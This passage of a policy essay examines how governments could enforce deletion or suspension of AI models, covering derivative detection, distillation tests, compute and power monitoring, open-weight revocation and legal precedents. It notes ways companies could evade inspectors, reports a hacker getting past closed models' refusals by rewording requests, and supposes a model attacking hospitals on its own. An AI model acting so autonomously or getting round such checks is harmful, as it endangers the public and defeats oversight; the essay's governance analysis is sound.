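Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when derivatives are rare. A regulator screening 10,000 models, 50 of them derivatives, would find about 44 of the derivatives and wrongly flag about 100 other models. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on the score alone. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing lineage tests can fail to distinguish models in many situations.

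Distillation is harder to detect because the new model need not share any of the original's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say no comparison of weights can detect it. Stemma's results don't show whether questioning the models works better, because the "distilled" models in its test also started from the source model's weights.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) tested a way to detect distillation. They trained 50 small models on a larger model's worked answers and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the larger model's text. One question revealed very little, but the combined results from 500 questions separated the two groups completely. The test identified every distilled model at a false-positive rate of about 2%. In a smaller experiment with a 5% threshold, it also identified models trained on paraphrased answers.

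The models had only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and training a hundred comparison models would be very expensive at the scale of a leading model. The test also assumes that the auditor has the questions the suspect model's developer used and knows how that developer trained it. That is plausible if the original model's developer kept good query logs, but much less so if the distiller used many false accounts.

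A developer can make detection easier by marking its model's answers in advance. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, that remains detectable in models trained on the marked text. Marks do not always carry over. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers tied a fingerprint to school mathematics problems and distilled models using 1,000 examples each. The fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 test answers when 5% of the examples were such problems, but in none when the examples included no such problems.

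These tests require something from the original model, so investigators should collect it before the company deletes the model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that does not require the original's weights, but it still compares the two models' responses. A small fingerprint and a file of saved answers would be fairly safe to keep, since nobody can run them as a model. The larger problem is that investigators can test only models they know about, so none of these methods would detect a derivative hidden on a private server.

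### Checking that a model is not running

If a company replaces a suspended chatbot with another model, a regulator could put Stemma's questions to the new service to check whether it is the old model under a different name. The method found 93.5% of pairs of related models, at a 1% false-positive rate, in tests that varied the instructions and settings a service might use. It is much harder to check whether the company is still using the old model internally.

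In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This could show that a particular server is running an approved model, but not what other servers are running. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-proof usage log, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters. Researchers have also broken the chip's protected mode at low cost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes secure memory that could keep a reliable record of a chip's computations, but leaves this to future research.

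Monfared and colleagues give a chip work to do and time its answers. One of their tests can show whether data is in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower. An inspector might use this test like a proof of erasure, by filling the chip's memory with test data so that no model fits beside it. But the developer could reload the model as soon as the inspector left.

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours a company has with the chip-hours it can explain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects leading companies to track their computing closely to control costs, but identifies sorting it by purpose as the main difficulty. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and can explain 99% of them. The missing 72,000 chip-hours could run six copies of a model all month on 16 chips each. Accounting must therefore be extremely accurate to rule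 out a single running copy.

It also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes completeness (accounting for every relevant chip) from correctness (the chips are doing the declared work). The paper looks for undeclared training through the electricity grid, but a few servers running one model would use far less power than training does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) acknowledges that a power meter also cannot confirm that declared work took place. A company could declare a large job, run a smaller one and use the difference for something else.

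More detailed electrical measurements can identify the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They used 17 AI models of 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. A detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule to detect a brief dip in power.

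Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognise only the declared work and to raise an alarm at anything else. On one chip running a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor also relies on initial recordings that contain only declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one hidden training run entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

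Neither experiment tried to identify which model was running. Such monitors could help enforce a ban on training, but they could not yet detect whether a company allowed to run some models is also running a prohibited one.

Records of network traffic might show which model a data centre is running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick some records, and the company would have to supply the original data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the declared model and compare its answers with the originals. If the company had misreported one record in 1,000, about 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

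Exactly repeating a model's calculations is still difficult, and the researchers have not built the device. It would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, but would not stop the work itself. That would still be useful, because a company's researchers usually work elsewhere and need to receive the model's answers.

On-site inspection is possible now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also lists remote video tours, in which an auditor directs the camera, as a relatively established way to confirm where chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A company could therefore stop the model before the inspectors arrived and restart it after they left.

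*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that, where other methods are not good enough, the operator switch off the chips and inspectors continually confirm that they stay off. This is strong evidence that the weights are not being run on those chips, but it also stops every other model that runs on them. A government could justify this much more easily for a few servers isolated after an incident than for a company's whole data centre.

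### Retraining after deletion

A developer that still has the training data and code can train a replacement for a deleted model. The new run starts from different random values, so a comparison of weights would probably classify the replacement as unrelated to the original, even if it had the same abilities.

Retraining a model is much easier to notice than running a hidden copy. Suppose training the original model took 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Retraining would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. Running one copy on 16 chips takes about 11,500 chip-hours a month. Inspectors who knew about the chips would be very unlikely to miss the retraining.

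A developer that had kept a checkpoint from 95% of the way through training could rebuild the deleted model with only about 3.5 million chip-hours of further training. A deletion order should therefore name the checkpoints as well as the final weights. Models trained further from a checkpoint would also be easier to trace, because they would share most of its weights.

The government could order the developer to delete the data and code too, but the same material usually supports other, lawful models. Much of the data may also be available on the public web. A ban on retraining would be hard to define, since a developer's next model normally uses much of the same data and is more capable than the last. A more workable rule would let the developer train new models but forbid it to use any that failed the tests the deleted model failed.

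How much deletion achieves depends on why the model was dangerous. If it attacked a hospital because of an odd aim it acquired in one training run, a new run might not produce the same aim. If it was dangerous because it was very good at finding software flaws, retraining with the same data and code would almost certainly produce that skill again. In that case, deletion prevents the theft of this particular file and delays the capability's return by however long retraining takes.

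### Sworn statements, whistleblowers and audits

Since no technical test can rule out a hidden copy, regulators also have to rely on people's word, as the FTC did when it accepted sworn statements from Everalbum. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison, so an executive who signs such a statement has a personal reason to check it. That threat doesn't uncover forgotten copies, so a regulator would learn more by making the company describe its search, including which servers, cloud accounts and backups it checked, who checked them and what they found. If a copy later turned up on a server the company said it had searched, someone would have to explain why.

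H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, would let officials take testimony under oath, subpoena documents, and audit a company's confirmation that it had obeyed an order. It would also excuse minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This would encourage a company to disclose a stray copy of a model it had shut down, but a company caught running such a copy could claim that it had only just found it.

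Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know the secret. If 20 employees knew that a company was still running a banned model, and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. If a single executive had kept a copy on a portable drive, the chance would be 5%. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose secret use or retraining, which take a team, than a stored copy. H.R. 9917 does not protect or reward whistleblowers. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but an unused copy of the weights might not qualify as one.

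Auditors can check a company's claims against its logs, bills and equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale describe its highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A simpler audit could still help a lot if it began before the incident, because an auditor who already had an inventory of the copies could check that each one was gone. An auditor who arrived afterwards would have to ask the company for the list.

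## Weights that have already been published

An auditor checking whether a company has deleted a model can start from the company's list of copies, but no one has such a list for an open-weight model. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. If a criminal then used the model to shut down a city's hospitals, or the model attacked them on its own during ordinary work, a government could not reach every copy, but it could give orders to the people who publish, host, sell and use the model.

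### The people an order could reach

Moonshot is in Beijing, so an American agency would need China's help to compel it. Even a willing developer can do little once others have the file. In April 2024 Microsoft released WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face, then promptly deleted it because nobody had tested the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded and reshared it, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues recount in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (2024).

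A developer can change every copy of a model's weights only before publication, while it still holds them all. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If Moonshot now released a safer version, nobody would have to install it.

Hosting sites are easier to deal with. Hugging Face is an American company and could take down Moonshot's page in minutes. It could also find exact copies by comparing file hashes. One user's copy of the earlier Kimi K3, posted with the model description from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. Their hashes would match the originals if the user had changed nothing. The site would need a similarity test to recognise compressed or fine-tuned versions.

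After past removals, users mostly reposted the files. When the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, users posted a copy on the same site. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, and users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. No government had ordered these removals. A legal ban would work better on American sites, but it would not bind ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, or file-sharing networks in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another. A ban would still make the model harder to get, since newcomers would have to find a slower source and trust that nobody had tampered with the weights.

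Cloud companies matter more, because few people own a machine with enough fast memory for 1.4 terabytes of weights. Some cloud companies sell access to the model itself. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires such a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed that threshold. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, Moonshot's contracts would identify the large hosts, and each host could switch the model off as easily as it could a closed model.

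Other customers rent bare chips and load whatever they like. A cloud company could scan their storage for the published files, but a customer can defeat the scan by encrypting them. A government could also require cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting a server large enough to run the model. That would deter some attackers in countries that adopted the rule, but it would not stop one who rented from a Chinese cloud company. TechNode reports that Huawei's chips can run K3.1 Pro, so cutting off American hardware would not help much either.

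Most companies that have built K3.1 Pro into their products would obey an order to stop using it. The biggest are easy to find, because the Kimi K3 licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. If the model attacked the hospitals on its own during ordinary work, the next attack would probably start at one of these companies, and an order could remove most of the danger within days. If a criminal directed the attack, the order would stop law-abiding companies from using the model but leave the criminal's copy running.

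The police cannot search for everyone who has a copy. A legislature could make possession a crime, as the British government proposed in 2025 for AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Such a law lets the police charge people they happen to find with a copy, and it deters cautious people. It is much easier to justify for a tool with one criminal purpose than for a general-purpose model, where it would immediately make thousands of researchers and programmers offenders.

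### Whether a developer can revoke an open licence

Developers usually publish weights under a licence that says what users may do with them. WizardLM-2 was released under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence which states that its copyright grant is irrevocable. Gagnon and colleagues, most of whom are lawyers, explain that developers using common open-source licences cannot take back the rights they have granted, even if they remove the files. A user can lose those rights by breaking the licence's conditions, but not because of an incident caused by someone else.

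Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that would let a developer add restrictions, require everyone to move to a newer version, or end all use of the model. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the notice. In their example users get 30 days. That would be far too long after an attack on hospitals, though the period is supposed to depend on the problem. They accept that a notice in the licence files would probably not reach everyone.

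Even a revocable licence may have little legal force if, as Henderson and Lemley argue, weights have no copyright. A statute could fill that gap. California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, and it separately requires the customer to stop using the system. A legislature could impose the same two duties when a model is involved in a serious incident. A customer who kept using the model would then be breaking the statute, whether or not the licence was enforceable. Honest companies would comply, but an order to deployers would reach roughly the same companies.

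### The 3D-printed gun files

The closest precedent for trying to withdraw a dangerous file is the long dispute over Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes designs for 3D-printable guns.

| Date | What officials or courts did | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | The State Department told the company to take down its files for a plastic pistol, under arms-export rules | People had downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites kept copies |
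| September 2016 | A federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the company's lawsuit continued | The same copies |
| July 2018 | The State Department settled and allowed publication; a judge in Seattle blocked that change four days after the company posted its files | Copies made in those four days; the company could still send files to American customers by post |
| April 2021 | Another appeals court let the government move such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post many of them online | Copies on other sites, and sharing within the United States by other means |
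| February 2026 | A third appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to New Jersey's law against distributing the files | Copies outside New Jersey's reach |

The 2018 injunction stopped the State Department from lifting its restriction on putting the files online. It did not order anyone to recover them. The judge noted that the company could still email or mail the files within the United States, and the company began selling them that way the next day.

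Governments won most of these rulings, yet the files have been available throughout. In the 2016 decision, the judges reasoned that if they wrongly allowed publication, even briefly, the files would be out for good, whereas if they wrongly kept the restriction, the company could publish later. This is a strong argument for stopping a release until a court has considered it, but a much weaker one once the file is public.

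The New Jersey case is still the most important for AI because it concerns whether the files themselves are speech. The state makes it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the argument that all computer code is speech and set out a five-factor test for deciding when it is (*Is Code Protected Speech?*). Defense Distributed lost because it had not supplied enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, Josh C reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. In its request for more time, Defense Distributed (2026) said one question is whether a publisher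 must prove that each file is expressive.

Weights are easier to control than gun files in one respect. A pistol design is a small file that can be printed on a cheap 3D printer, while K3.1 Pro needs an expensive server that most people have to rent. This advantage doesn't last long. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier.

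### Software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change or remove the core programs. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. Treasury relied on an emergency-powers statute that lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest.

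In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. It also rejected Treasury's arguments that they were contracts or services. The judges noted that the programs had kept working during the sanctions for anyone with an internet connection. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

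Moonshot likewise cannot stop anyone from using a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, so the ruling would be a serious obstacle to sanctioning the model itself. It would be less of an obstacle to orders against people who hold copies, because whoever controls the drive a copy is on can delete it, whereas no single person could have deleted the Tornado Cash programs. The ruling also interprets only one statute and binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

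Treasury could instead sanction Moonshot, which is plainly a foreign company with property. Americans could then no longer pay Moonshot or sign its hosting agreement. Large American cloud providers would have to drop the model or break its licence, but a small company with a downloaded copy would be almost unaffected. The government can also prosecute people. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, even though sanctions on the software had failed.

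### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what the US government can do about published weights, but nobody yet knows how much. The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 a federal court held that its source code, the version programmers write and read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 and found the licensing scheme unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding appeals ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a different appeals court also held that source code is protected.

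Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Bernstein won because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Weights are more like object code, which only gives instructions to a machine, because no one can learn the ideas of Moonshot's engineers by reading a trillion numbers. The New Jersey ruling supports this view. Everytown Law, which campaigns for gun control, notes that the court distinguished code from inherently expressive writing such as musical scores.

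The best argument for giving published weights First Amendment protection is that people learn from them. Researchers study weights to find out how models store facts or why models deceive, and scientists publish them so that others can check and extend their work. Having a practical function doesn't automatically remove protection either. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for copying DVDs, a federal appeals court accepted that runnable code may be speech, though the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does. If courts judged each file separately, a university that published a small model to demonstrate a finding would have a good case, and a company releasing a commercial product would have a weaker one. An American hosting site would have to make the case for K3.1 Pro, because a foreign company publishing from abroad has no First Amendment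 rights of its own. Americans do have a right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down restrictions on communist mail.

If weights are speech, a ban on publishing them is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction courts distrust most. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, such as forbidding a scientist to publish research, from administrative ones, such as requiring approval before a product's release. The government can justify a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts accept an administrative restraint more readily if the delay is short, a judge can review the restraint quickly and officials have to prove their case.

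Suppressing something already public is particularly hard to justify. In 1979 the government got a court order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Judges have disagreed about whether wide copying defeats an injunction. The trial judge in *Corley* worried that an injunction would come too late, but still banned the magazine *2600* from posting the DVD program, and the appeals court upheld him. In 2004 a California court lifted an injunction against another publisher of the same program because the program was no longer secret. A government seeking to remove K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face would need evidence that removal still prevented some attacks, for instance because most attackers used the first copy they found.

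Mark and Scher would treat a restriction on access to a hosted model as an administrative prior restraint too. In practice, the government would find a suspension much easier to defend, because it stops a company from operating a service but leaves everyone free to publish research about the model, and it can end in days. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. An agency could make a similar argument if it suspended a model for breaking into hospital computer systems, but not if it suspended the model for its political answers.

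### What suspending a closed model achieves

If downloadable models soon match closed ones, a government order may disrupt a company's business and achieve very little. Uren (2026) made this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, two weeks after the Fable 5 order. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to improve their defences instead. He cites an unskilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and the hacker got round these by rewording the requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own machine.

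How far open models trail closed ones depends on what researchers measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a public closed model reached it. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI put the best open model they tested, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind at hacking.

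In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

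In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a hacking evaluation on which the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had earlier said it was reducing the model's hacking abilities. If the Commerce Department had kept Mythos 5 offline permanently from 12 June, anyone could still have downloaded a roughly comparable model less than five months later.

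Five months can be useful if defenders spend them repairing flaws that an attacker with K3.1 Pro could otherwise exploit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and the company benefits from the conclusion that limited release of closed models is safer.

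After flaws are found, the fixes still have to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A hospital that takes six months to install updates would gain little from a five-month delay. The delay would be much more useful if the suspension exempted defenders, which the June order did not do.

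The time gained also depends on when the order comes. If an open equivalent appears six months after a closed model's release, suspending the closed model in its first week delays attackers by nearly six months, but suspending it after five months delays them by only a few weeks. Most incidents will happen after a model has been in use for some time, so suspensions that respond to incidents will tend to gain less. An early suspension might also delay the open equivalent, because developers of open models can train them on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation.

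Uren's argument applies to abilities that many models share. It is much weaker if one closed model has started attacking hospitals on its own while doing ordinary work. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro is just as good at hacking, that would be no reason to leave the faulty model running.
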